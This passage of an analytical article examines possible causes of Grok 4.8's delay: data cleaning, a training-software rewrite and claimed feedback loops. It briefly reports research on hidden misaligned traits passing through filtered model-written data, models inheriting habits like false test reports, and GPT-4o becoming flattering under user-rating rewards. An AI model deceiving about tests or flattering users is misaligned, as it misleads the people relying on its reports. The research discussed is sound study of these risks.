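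Cleaning is also more likely to wrongly remove unusual or difficult answers than routine ones, because they look more like mistakes. If half of the 19,000 lost examples came from a group of 50,000 on hard tasks, the company would lose 19% of that group, and the dataset would become easier as well as cleaner.

The company also doesn't know any of these numbers in advance. If reviewers check 1,000 examples from the cleaned set, they should expect about 11 bad ones but could easily find 5 or 18. The true share could then be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2%.

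### What experiments have found

Zhou, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the classic case for small, clean fine-tuning sets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test requests, human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model, one on 2,000 filtered answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the other on 2,000 unfiltered ones. A model grading the results on a six-point scale gave the first copy 3.83 and the second 3.33. Training on up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind brought no improvement.

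Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style and format. When Grok 4.6 came out, SiliconANGLE similarly described supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as mainly a way to get answers into a user-friendly format. That was a fair summary for the chatbots of 2023, but it is less adequate for an agent, whose fine-tuning examples also teach it when to open a file, run a test or give up.

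There is comparable evidence for pretraining at larger scale. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that repeating a heavily filtered dataset up to ten times can give better results than one pass over the unfiltered set, which was ten times larger. This required changes to the training recipe, and the same ratio may not hold for SFT.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared what SFT and RL teach a model. In one task, a card game, the model combined four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigation, with compass directions in training and left and right in the test. All the runs in the table started from the same checkpoint and used only text.

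| Success under the changed rules | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

More SFT had taught the model to repeat procedures that no longer worked. RL still needed some SFT, because without it the model didn't follow instructions well enough for RL to make progress. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint that had copied its examples too closely, RL could not restore the lost flexibility. That finding is the most relevant to Grok 4.8 because it suggests that RL can't always repair poor fine-tuning.

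The model had only 11 billion parameters and the tasks were narrow. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to generalize to training data in which the instructions never vary, and finds that SFT generalizes far better when the prompts vary more and the examples include worked reasoning. If that is right, there is even more reason to revise the examples.

A company also has trouble telling whether revised data is better. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik, Padthe and colleagues (2025) used more than a million hours of chip time to train hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and test them on seven math benchmarks. They found that a checkpoint's score after SFT did not reliably predict its score after RL. For instance, training only on short examples could raise the SFT score but often gave a worse final model than training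 on examples of mixed length. RL sometimes worked better on the base model than on a fine-tuned checkpoint with higher scores.

For example, checkpoint A might always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while checkpoint B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. On a test with one attempt per task, A scores 60% and B about 50%, so A looks better. But in RL the model attempts each task several times, and with eight attempts B solves 99.6% of the tasks at least once, while A still solves 60%. B therefore produces successful attempts to reinforce on almost every task, whereas A provides nothing to learn from because its attempts at a given task either all succeed or all fail. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that success over many attempts predicted the final result much better than the usual score did. The loss on reasoning examples kept out of training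 was also a much better predictor.

Filtering can also miss traits that a model passes on through the examples it writes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 sequences. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the model writing the numbers had learned to misbehave. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions.

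A filter that reads the examples one at a time is unlikely to catch such a trait, because nothing in the text looks wrong. But the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. Grok 4.6 was exposed to this risk because it was fine-tuned from Grok 4.5 and learned from its answers. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.8 probably has its own base model, so older Groks should pass hidden traits to it much less easily. They would still pass on visible habits, such as padding or false reports on tests.

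### Where the time goes

Fine-tuning itself is quick. If a million examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the set would have 5 billion tokens. xAI reported in its European disclosure that it trained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 2,000 times as many. On hardware built for pretraining, a company could repeat supervised fine-tuning in days or less.

The slow parts are finding the fault, deciding what a good answer looks like and repeating RL. Suppose that revising the data takes ten days, SFT two days and RL three weeks. If a fault shows up in the SFT checkpoint, the company needs 12 days to produce a new checkpoint. If the fault shows up only at the end of RL, it needs 33 days to produce another finished model. SFT scores can be misleading, so the company may need at least a trial run of RL to know whether the new data has helped. Testing the data on a smaller model is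 faster, but a small model may fail at long agent tasks for reasons unrelated to the data.

A problem with training data reportedly set xAI's work back two to three weeks. An employee had deleted important data by mistake, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which cites the news site The Information. The article doesn't connect the accident with Grok 4.8.

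Earlier releases show roughly how long xAI takes when the stages after pretraining go fairly well. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026) reported on July 22 that Musk expected a model with about 2 trillion parameters to finish training that week. That model very probably became Grok 4.7, which reached the public 57 days after the week ended, including the nine days lost to the length penalty. Grok 4.5 had taken about 44 days from a similar point. If Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining by September 20 and kept to the same pace, xAI would have released it between November 3 and 16.

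By December 6, Grok 4.8 was 77 days past Musk's deadline but only about three to five weeks behind xAI's own recent pace. One extra round of data revision and fine-tuning could account for most of that smaller delay, but so could other causes, such as the new software or a pretraining run that ended late.

IT之家 reported that Musk forecast in September that RL would start within days, so he presumably thought the fine-tuning data was ready or nearly ready. That suggests xAI probably found the faults after a first attempt at fine-tuning, rather than having planned a long clean-up from the start. Alternatively, Musk may have left SFT out of his estimate.

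### What might xAI have had to clean?

xAI has not said what was wrong with the data, or even that anything was. Its public documents and press reports suggest four candidates, none of which the company has confirmed as a cause of the delay.

The data that most likely needed cleaning is text written by xAI's own models, such as the SFT examples that SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write for Grok 4.6. The launch post for Grok 4.7 doesn't describe its SFT data, but SpaceXAI does mention training that model to work natively with Grok Bot. If Grok 4.8 inherited examples written by Grok 4.5, xAI had good reason to replace them, because a larger model trained to imitate a much weaker one would learn the weaker model's mistakes and its habit of stopping early. By September, Grok 4.7 was available to write better examples.

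Another possibility is that data from Cursor needed cleaning. The Grok 4.6 model card mentions anonymized "workflow data", which was added to the records Cursor had supplied for Grok 4.5. Records of real work contain failed attempts, abandoned fixes and bad code that a developer accepted, and they can include passwords and personal details. Such records are useful in pretraining, where the model learns what programming looks like, but they need much more careful selection before they can be used in fine-tuning as examples of how to behave. xAI had already worked on data selection for Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (Constellation Research, 2026) quotes the company on removing duplicates, scoring quality and choosing material by subject.

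In July, Musk said xAI would use SpaceX's engineering records for supplemental training, except for material under US arms export controls. IT之家 expected those rules to exclude the core technology of the Merlin and Raptor rocket engines, and guidance and control systems, but to allow manufacturing methods and Starlink hardware designs. On August 4, Musk told investors that practically everything SpaceX had ever produced would go into Grok's training, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练* (2026). He then told employees that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) notes that SpaceX has not explained which categories of employee data this covers.

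Screening export-controlled files could take a long time, because even one file that gets through could be a legal problem, so a filter that catches 80% isn't good enough. But Musk spoke of using SpaceX's files in supplemental training, which comes before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and somebody would have to turn a drawing or a test log into an example answer before it could be used in SFT. If SpaceX's records had been the main problem, the delay would probably have come before fine-tuning, the stage Musk mentioned.

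The remaining candidate is the output of rival models. The Decoder reports that Musk admitted in court in the spring, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok. He called the practice standard in the industry. Training a model on another's outputs is called distillation. The Information, citing six people involved with the work, reports that xAI also trained its coding models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude for months. After Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January, engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI.

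xAI's European disclosure neither confirms nor rules this out. Asked which models on the market it had used to generate training data, the company listed only its own, "including Grok 4.3". It then wrote that it also uses "other models" to generate examples for instruction following, reasoning and coding, among other things. The form puts that answer under a heading that includes a provider's own unreleased models, so "other models" could well mean those.

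Outputs from rival models could also have entered xAI's training data through Cursor, even if xAI didn't intend it. Cursor sold access to other companies' models for years, so its records of developers working with agents may include answers from those models. Whether xAI filters them out is unknown.

xAI has reasons to remove such answers even when they are excellent. They might expose the company to legal claims, and they carry the habits of the models that wrote them. In December 2023, an early Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy, and an xAI engineer explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's answers from the web. Microsoft AI (2026) reports a much stricter policy for pretraining its model MAI-Thinking-1. It uses no text generated by language models and tries to remove any it finds in the data it collects. xAI could hardly adopt that policy for fine-tuning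 without giving up the method it used for Grok 4.6.

### Musk's earlier complaints about training data

Musk has made much broader complaints about training data before. On June 21, 2025, he wrote on X that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He said there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

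That plan concerned pretraining data, which is far larger than the SFT data. Rewriting 10 trillion tokens would cost $60 million at the $6 per million tokens that xAI now charges for Grok's output, compared with $30,000 for the 5 billion tokens in the hypothetical fine-tuning set. xAI could afford either. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a model that deletes errors will also delete true statements it misclassifies as false, and there is no test suite for history or politics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of rewriting history to suit his views. xAI has not shown that it carried out the plan in full. The closest documented step is the regeneration of SFT examples for Grok 4.6, which covered a small part of the data and mostly technical subjects.

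In July 2025, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler, Musk again blamed garbage in the underlying model. He said its successor, V7, would be much better because xAI was choosing its data far more selectively. Ten months later, he made a similar promise about V9, which very likely became Grok 4.5. According to Coinlive, an aggregator relaying the Chinese news service Odaily, he said the V8 base model was still limited by the quality and coverage of its data, and that V9 improved on it in data cleaning, training methods and size.

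Musk took a more relaxed view of training data in court. When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist content, Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make a person racist or sexist, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The argument has some merit for pretraining, where a model is trained on all sorts of text and later training selects among the behaviors it could produce. But it is a poor defense of bad fine-tuning data, because SFT trains the model to give the answers in that data.

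The complaints also mix technical faults (errors and thin coverage) with political slant. Tests and expert reviewers can at least partly measure the technical faults, but Musk's own judgment seems to have set the standard for slant. He didn't say in his November remark about Grok 4.8 which kind of problem xAI was fixing. Technical faults seem more likely for a model meant for coding and office work, but he has now promised better data for at least three generations of Grok, so the promise alone is weak evidence of what went wrong with this one.

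## How much of the delay could the software rewrite explain?

RL started about seven weeks late, and the software rewrite could explain nearly all of that delay or almost none of it, because xAI probably worked on the software and the data at the same time. Musk called the rewrite "one reason" for the longer development, which is more explicit than what he said about the data. If the software did hold up RL, the delay most likely came from the new inference software, which runs a model to produce answers. RL can't start without it, and xAI planned to write it last.

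### What xAI replaced

JAX lets a developer write a model's calculations in Python, which is easy to write but slow to run. It calculates how changing each parameter would affect the loss. A compiler then turns the calculations into instructions for the chips and divides the work among them. The developer doesn't have to make many of the decisions about which chip holds which numbers and when to send them across the network, but the compiler's general rules may suit a particular cluster poorly.

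SGLang handles inference. It groups requests so that the chips can process many at once, and it keeps intermediate results for reuse. Reuse helps in RL because, for example, eight attempts at the averaging function all begin with the same request, which SGLang can process just once.

In late May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had "almost finished" version 1.0 of its own training software in C. The company designed it for one cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) adds that the code included a little C++, and that inference software in C would come next, to run reinforcement learning at high speed on the same chips.

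At the launch of Grok 4.5 in July, 量子位's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026) reported that xAI had yet to switch on optimized inference software, which might double the model's top speed of 80 tokens per second. This supports the idea that the pretraining software was ready first, though the article doesn't say whether the inference software was the C software.

### Why RL needs both halves

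Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in RL the model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them, and it has to generate new ones after each update.

Suppose one round of RL takes 100 minutes, with 80 for writing and scoring attempts and 20 for updating the model. Making the training software four times faster shortens the round to 85 minutes. Making the writing and scoring four times faster shortens it to 40, and doing both shortens it to 25. A company that had rewritten only its training software would therefore speed up RL only slightly.

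The training software also has to send the whole model to the inference software after every update. At two bytes per parameter, Grok 4.8's 2.5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes. If the inference software stops working, the training software soon runs out of attempts to learn from. The inference software can keep producing attempts if the training software stops, but the model no longer improves.

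### How slow was the old software?

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the useful computation done in training divided by the chips' theoretical maximum. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 600 billion operations per token. A chip with a maximum of 2,000 trillion operations per second could process at most 3,333 tokens per second. If it processes 333, its MFU is 10%.

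Musk said the new software relied heavily on pipeline parallelism, in which groups of chips each hold some of the model's layers and pass data from one group to the next. Much of the loss comes from chips waiting, because the later groups have nothing to do at the start of a batch and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. With *s* groups and a batch cut into *m* pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (*s* − 1)/(*m* + *s* − 1) of the time. For 16 groups, that is 19% with 64 pieces and 5.5% with 256, but very small pieces can make each chip less efficient.

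xAI's own management thought the old results were poor. In an April memo, the division's new president, Michael Nicolls, called its training performance "embarrassingly low" and promised a significant improvement within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* gives the figure as about 11%, from a person who had seen it in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the publication that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

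SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, put the old JAX software's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at under 10%. Its post is available only through an AI-written summary, gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*. The post reportedly added that Nvidia's JAX team had given priority to xAI for two years, and that xAI was building the replacement with Grok Build, its own coding tool. The two figures are close, but they may share a source inside xAI, so they can't be treated as independent measurements.

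Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares xAI's 11% with 43–46% for Meta and Google, and treats it as equivalent to only about 60,000 working chips. This is misleading because no large training run gets close to 100%, and by the same arithmetic Meta and Google would be leaving more than half of their chips unused.

Software may not have been the only problem. According to Tom's Hardware, mixing chip types made Colossus 1, xAI's first large cluster, inefficient for training. When chips have to finish each step together, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The Information also mentions that chips sit idle between experiments while researchers study the results. A uniform cluster would fix the first problem, and better planning would reduce the idle time, with or without a software rewrite.

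### Is a tenfold speedup possible?

Musk claimed a "potential" improvement over JAX of more than an order of magnitude for large runs. If the old software reached 11% utilization, this is impossible on the same chips with the same arithmetic, because even perfect utilization would be only 9.1 times faster. If the old software reached just under 10%, the new software would need almost 100% utilization to be more than ten times faster.

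The claim could still be true of a different comparison. Utilization under JAX might have dropped to 4% on a run that used all 220,000 chips, which would make 40% a tenfold improvement. Musk might also have counted a switch to lower-precision arithmetic, which the chips can do faster. He didn't give his baseline, and xAI hasn't published a utilization figure for the finished software.

Costello (2026), a competitor, responded within a day or so with *xAI and 10X Training*, which advertises more than 80% utilization on Nvidia's B200 chips for software from his company, Ceramic. He says several cloud and chip companies have tested the software. Even 80% would be only about eight times xAI's old utilization. A rise to 40%, or about four times the old speed, seems a more reasonable guess for xAI.

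### When a rewrite pays for itself

A training run that takes 60 days at 10% utilization takes 15 days at 40%. If the rewrite delays the start of the first run by 45 days, that run still finishes on the same day it would have without the rewrite, and every later run of the same size takes 45 fewer days.

| Utilization after the rewrite | Length of the run | Days saved per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
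| 10% (no improvement) | 60 days | 0 |
| 20% | 30 days | 30 |
| 40% | 15 days | 45 |
| 80% | 7.5 days | 52.5 |

Early improvements save the most time. Going from 10% to 20% saves 30 days, whereas going from 40% to 80% saves only 7.5. xAI also kept releasing models while its engineers wrote the new software, so the rewrite probably caused less waiting than the example assumes.

So the rewrite could have made Grok 4.8 miss Musk's September forecast even if the model still came out sooner than it would have with JAX. Most of the pretraining was over when he made the forecast, so his schedule already included any days the new software had saved there, but not any problems it caused later.

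### When the two programs disagree

New numerical software can fail in obvious ways, such as crashing whenever one chip breaks down. It can also keep running and produce slightly wrong numbers, which is much harder to notice.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Training software and inference software usually add in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they have the same parameters.

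RL is sensitive to this because the basic method assumes that the model it is updating also wrote the attempts. Small differences in random directions largely cancel out. But if the two programs differ by an average of 0.1% per token in one direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token attempt differ by a factor of about 22,000. Agents' attempts are often that long or longer.

Developers can correct for the mismatch by multiplying a token's influence on the update by a weight, π/μ, where π is the token's probability according to the training software and μ is its probability according to the inference software. If π is 0.02 and μ is 0.01, the inference software produces the token half as often as the training software would, so the token counts double. When the correction is applied to whole attempts, a weight can become so large that a single attempt dominates the update. Developers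 therefore usually cap the weights, which makes training steadier but slightly biased.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same request 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the inference software grouped requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order in which it added numbers. In an RL run without the π/μ correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when they either added the correction or made the two programs produce exactly the same numbers.

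*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the mismatch to the number format. The usual format, BF16, keeps 8 significant binary digits. FP16 takes up the same space but keeps 11, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller, and RL was more stable with it. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers.

In mixture-of-experts models like Grok 4.5, a tiny rounding difference can change which parameters the model uses for a token. The results of the two programs can then differ by much more than a rounding error.

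xAI hasn't said that Grok 4.8 had any of these problems. Its old software carried the same risk, since different groups had written JAX and SGLang. By writing both halves itself, xAI could have them share the same routines and match exactly. But it also gave up two programs that many other users had tested for years, and would have had to find the faults in its own code during its own runs.

A mismatch can also look like bad fine-tuning data, because either can make scores stall or fall during RL. To tell them apart, xAI could load one checkpoint into both programs and compare their probabilities for the same text, token by token. It could also use the new software to rerun RL from Grok 4.7's SFT checkpoint, which had already been through RL successfully. If that run failed too, the data for Grok 4.8 would be an unlikely cause.

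### Dividing the delay

If the work ran in parallel, there is no good way to assign each cause a percentage of the delay. xAI's structure allowed parallel work. Business Insider reports that in the April reorganization, Nicolls put data under Matt Monson, computing infrastructure under Daniel Dueri, and RL and the rest of post-training under Aditya Gupta.

RL can start only when both the SFT checkpoint and the software are ready. In these invented cases, RL always starts 45 days after pretraining ends.

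| SFT checkpoint ready | Software ready | RL start if the software had been ready on day 0 | RL start if the checkpoint had been ready on day 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 45 | Day 20 | Day 45 | Day 20 |
| Day 20 | Day 45 | Day 20 | Day 45 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |

In the first case, the software was 20 days late but didn't delay anything. In the third, fixing either problem alone would have saved no time. Musk could truthfully call the rewrite "one reason" in the second case and, more loosely, in the third.

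The software rewrite and the data cleaning may not have run entirely in parallel. Testing an SFT checkpoint requires inference, so unfinished inference software could have delayed the discovery of faults in the data. xAI could have avoided this by testing with SGLang, but it would have had to convert the model to a format SGLang could read.

In principle, xAI could have used the old software for RL as well. Grok 4.7 had presumably just gone through RL on it, and Grok 4.8 isn't much larger. At Grok 4.7's pace, Grok 4.8 would have come out by mid-November. If xAI held RL back for the new software, waiting probably lengthened this model's development, though faster pretraining may have made up for that and later models should benefit from the new software.

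The software seems slightly more likely than the data to have set the date. Musk explicitly called it a reason, and xAI had left the part that RL depends on for last. But his September forecast implies that he thought both the inference software and the data were nearly ready. xAI has not published when pretraining ended, when it had an SFT checkpoint it was willing to use, or when the new inference software first worked at full scale, so an outsider can't settle the question.

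## What could the "positive feedback loop" be?

In a positive feedback loop, an improvement makes the next improvement easier or faster. Musk's phrase could refer to at least four things. Evaluation scores may simply have been rising during RL. A better model may have been learning more from each round of RL. People's work in Cursor and Grok Bot may be supplying training data. Or Grok may be helping to build its own successor. Musk's original post and its date are unconfirmed.

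| Explanation | About Grok 4.8's own training? | Under way by November 10? | A real loop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores rise during RL | Yes | Yes, by Musk's account | No |
| Each round of RL teaches more than the last | Yes | Plausibly | Yes, for a while |
| Users' work becomes training data | Mostly about later models | Only with earlier Groks | Yes, if better models attract more use |
| Grok helps build its successor | Partly | Reportedly | Yes, if better models help more |

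Musk reportedly said that training was now in the loop, which favors the two explanations inside the RL run.

### Rising scores

On November 10, according to EconoTimes, Musk said that Grok 4.8's evaluation scores were improving during RL. If this is what he meant, "positive feedback loop" was a loose name for training that was going well. Scores can rise for weeks because the training software keeps making successful attempts more likely, without any gain speeding up the next one as it would in a real feedback loop. Musk also said that the model did not yet impress him, which fits steady progress better than accelerating progress.

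Steady progress in RL can still produce a large improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss (the average −log *p* penalty on text they had not seen) was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL. Grok 4.8 could therefore have improved a lot after November 10 without any feedback loop.

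### Learning more from each round

RL does contain a real loop, at least on hard tasks. A task teaches nothing when every attempt gets the same result. If each of eight attempts passes with probability *p*, all eight pass with probability *p*⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. The chance that the task teaches something is therefore

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

A model that rarely succeeds learns little from most tasks. Once it succeeds a bit more often, more of its tasks have both passes and failures, so it learns more from the next round.

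The amount the model learns per round also depends on its success rate, *p*. In the simplest model of RL, a single number *z* sets this rate, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. RL moves *z* in proportion to how fast the average score rises with *z*, which is also *p*(1 − *p*). Each round therefore raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)². The last column of the table gives this speed relative to its peak.

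| Success rate | Chance that eight attempts teach something | Speed of improvement (peak = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 15% | 0.006 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.13 |
| 98% | 15% | 0.006 |

By this measure, a model with a 20% success rate improves 67 times as fast as one with a 2% success rate. Above 50%, improvement slows as the success rate rises, and at 90% the model improves about an eighth as fast as it does at 50%.

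A real run mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the model solves 400 of its 1,000 tasks 2% of the time, another 400 tasks 20% of the time, and the other 200 tasks 90% of the time. Each stage of training then raises the success rate on every task by one step along the scale 2%, 20%, 90%, 99%, 99.9%.

| | At the start | After one stage | After two stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 27% | 64% | 96% |
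| Tasks expected to teach something | 51% | 58% | 26% |

The loop strengthens slightly in the first stage and fades in the second, but the average score rises throughout, so someone who saw only the scores would not notice that the tasks were running out.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University measured how much this can matter. The number of tasks their model solved on every attempt grew during RL. They changed the software to discard any task on which all attempts had the same result and to draw new ones until the batch was full. With several other changes already in place, this one raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

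This explanation fits both "training" and "now". Cursor had designed many of the tasks for Grok 4.5 so that even leading models failed at them, and xAI trained Grok 4.7 on still harder ones. A new base model starting on such tasks would probably improve slowly at first and then much faster. If xAI's engineers saw that happen in early November, Musk could have called it a positive feedback loop without exaggerating. But many RL runs on hard tasks go through this temporary phase, so it would be weak evidence that Grok 4.8 was catching up with its rivals.

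### How large can a loop get?

Suppose the first gain is *a*, and each gain produces a further gain *g* times as large. The total is

*a* + *ga* + *g*²*a* + … = *a*/(1 − *g*)

when *g* is below 1. With *g* = 0.5 the loop doubles the first gain, and with *g* = 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. When *g* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Both cases are positive feedback loops, but only the second is the kind that people have in mind when they talk about AI improvement taking off.

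Here is the total when the first gain is 4 points. The last row has no feedback, and engineers add 4 points in every round by other means, such as more chips or better tasks.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Eventual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *g* = 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8.0 | 8 |
| *g* = 0.8 | 4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 20 |
| *g* = 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 | No limit |
| *g* = 1.1 | 4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 63.7 | No limit |
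| No loop, 4 points added each round | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 | No limit while the work continues |

Scores rise in every row, so a report of rising scores doesn't show which row applies. Even with exact scores, three rounds would barely separate *g* = 0.8 from *g* = 1.1, because the totals differ by 3.4 points and a score near 50% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2.2 points. More rounds would settle that comparison but could never separate *g* = 1 from the row without a loop, because their scores are identical.

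Scores on most tests can't exceed 100%, so they eventually flatten even if the underlying loop is getting stronger. *g* can also change during training. In the simple model of RL, successive gains grow until the success rate reaches 50% and then shrink, as if *g* had started above 1 and dropped below it.

To measure *g*, a developer has to stop one round's improvement from feeding into the next. It could, for example, run the next round twice, with and without the previous round's improvement, and compare the two gains.

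### Users' work as training data

Companies often hope for a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose work then supplies data for a better model. The loop's strength, *g*, is the effect of model quality on use multiplied by the effect of added user data on the next model. As an invented example, suppose a 1% better model brings 3% more use, and 1% more user data makes the next model 0.1% better. Then *g* is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the loop adds about 43% to the first gain. Each round's gain would be larger than the last only if a 1% better model brought more than 10% more use. The effect of added data is usually small for a company that already has a lot of it, since new records mostly repeat what the old ones contain.

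xAI used Cursor's records to train Grok 4.5, which scored much higher than Grok 4.3. But Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of the model it replaced, so nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the gain came from the records. Using years of records for the first time can also bring a large gain that later models will not repeat, because they can add only what users have done since.

In November, Musk could have meant a loop in which users help to improve the model, since he had promised something similar before. On February 17, 2026, he announced a public beta of Grok 4.2 and asked users for critical feedback. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the model would be capable of "rapid learning" and improve weekly. But on November 10, Grok Bot's users were still waiting for access to Grok 4.8. Their work with Grok 4.7 could have helped to train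 the new model, but they could not yet have reported on how it performed.

Grok Bot's data may also be harder to use than Cursor's. Big Hat Group describes Grok Bot's connections to accounting software, recruiting software and video meetings, and a November update that lets one agent in Slack, a workplace chat program, hand work to another. A company can check a code fix by running tests, but it often has only the user's reaction to judge an email or a hiring summary by. Business customers may refuse to let xAI train on such material.

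Public anger has already led xAI to give up some data. The programmer Simon Willison recounts on his blog how users discovered that Grok's command-line coding tool could upload the whole directory they ran it in. One user reported that it had taken private keys, a password database, photos and documents. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Read literally, his promise covers more than the accidental uploads. It probably doesn't cover Cursor's records, but Musk didn't define its limits.

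Users' approval can also push a model in a bad direction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed the model toward answers people liked and may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

### Grok as a developer of Grok

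The most ambitious explanation is that Grok now helps make the next Grok. Some evidence supports this. Grok 4.5 wrote fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, AI agents built practice environments for Grok 4.5's RL, and xAI was writing its new training software with Grok Build, according to gentic.news.

The account of the software is second-hand. xAI has not published, for any of the three areas, how much time the models saved, how much of their work engineers had to redo, or whether a newer Grok did better than an older one. Without that last comparison, there is no evidence of a feedback loop, because a company can use the same model for years to write useful code without that code leading to a better coding model.

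The software is an odd example because Musk named the rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer. Grok may have helped write the system that trained it and still have been delayed by it. The benefit would then appear mainly in later models, which doesn't fit well with a remark about training "now". Model-written data fits slightly better, since xAI had revised the fine-tuning set before this RL run. If Grok 4.7 wrote better examples than Grok 4.5 had, each generation would improve the next one's starting point. But Musk didn't say which model, if any, had revised the data.

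One pass through such a loop can bring only a small gain. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a coding agent based on its Gemini models had sped up an important routine used in training Gemini by 23%. The routine accounted for only a small part of training, so total training time fell by 1%. The agent did the work in days, where experts had needed weeks, so it reduced engineering time by much more than training time.

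The same problem limits any loop in which AI speeds up only some of the work. If developing a model takes 40 days of writing code and preparing data and 60 days of training runs, an AI that does the first part four times faster shortens the project from 100 days to 70. An AI that did it instantly would shorten the project to 60. Further progress has to come from making the training runs shorter or more useful.

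Developers' own impressions are poor evidence of a speedup. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, reports a randomized trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have become far more capable since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about xAI's engineers in late 2026. The developers' misjudgment is a better reason for caution, because Musk gave no measurement with his remark.

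### OpenAI's figures for comparison

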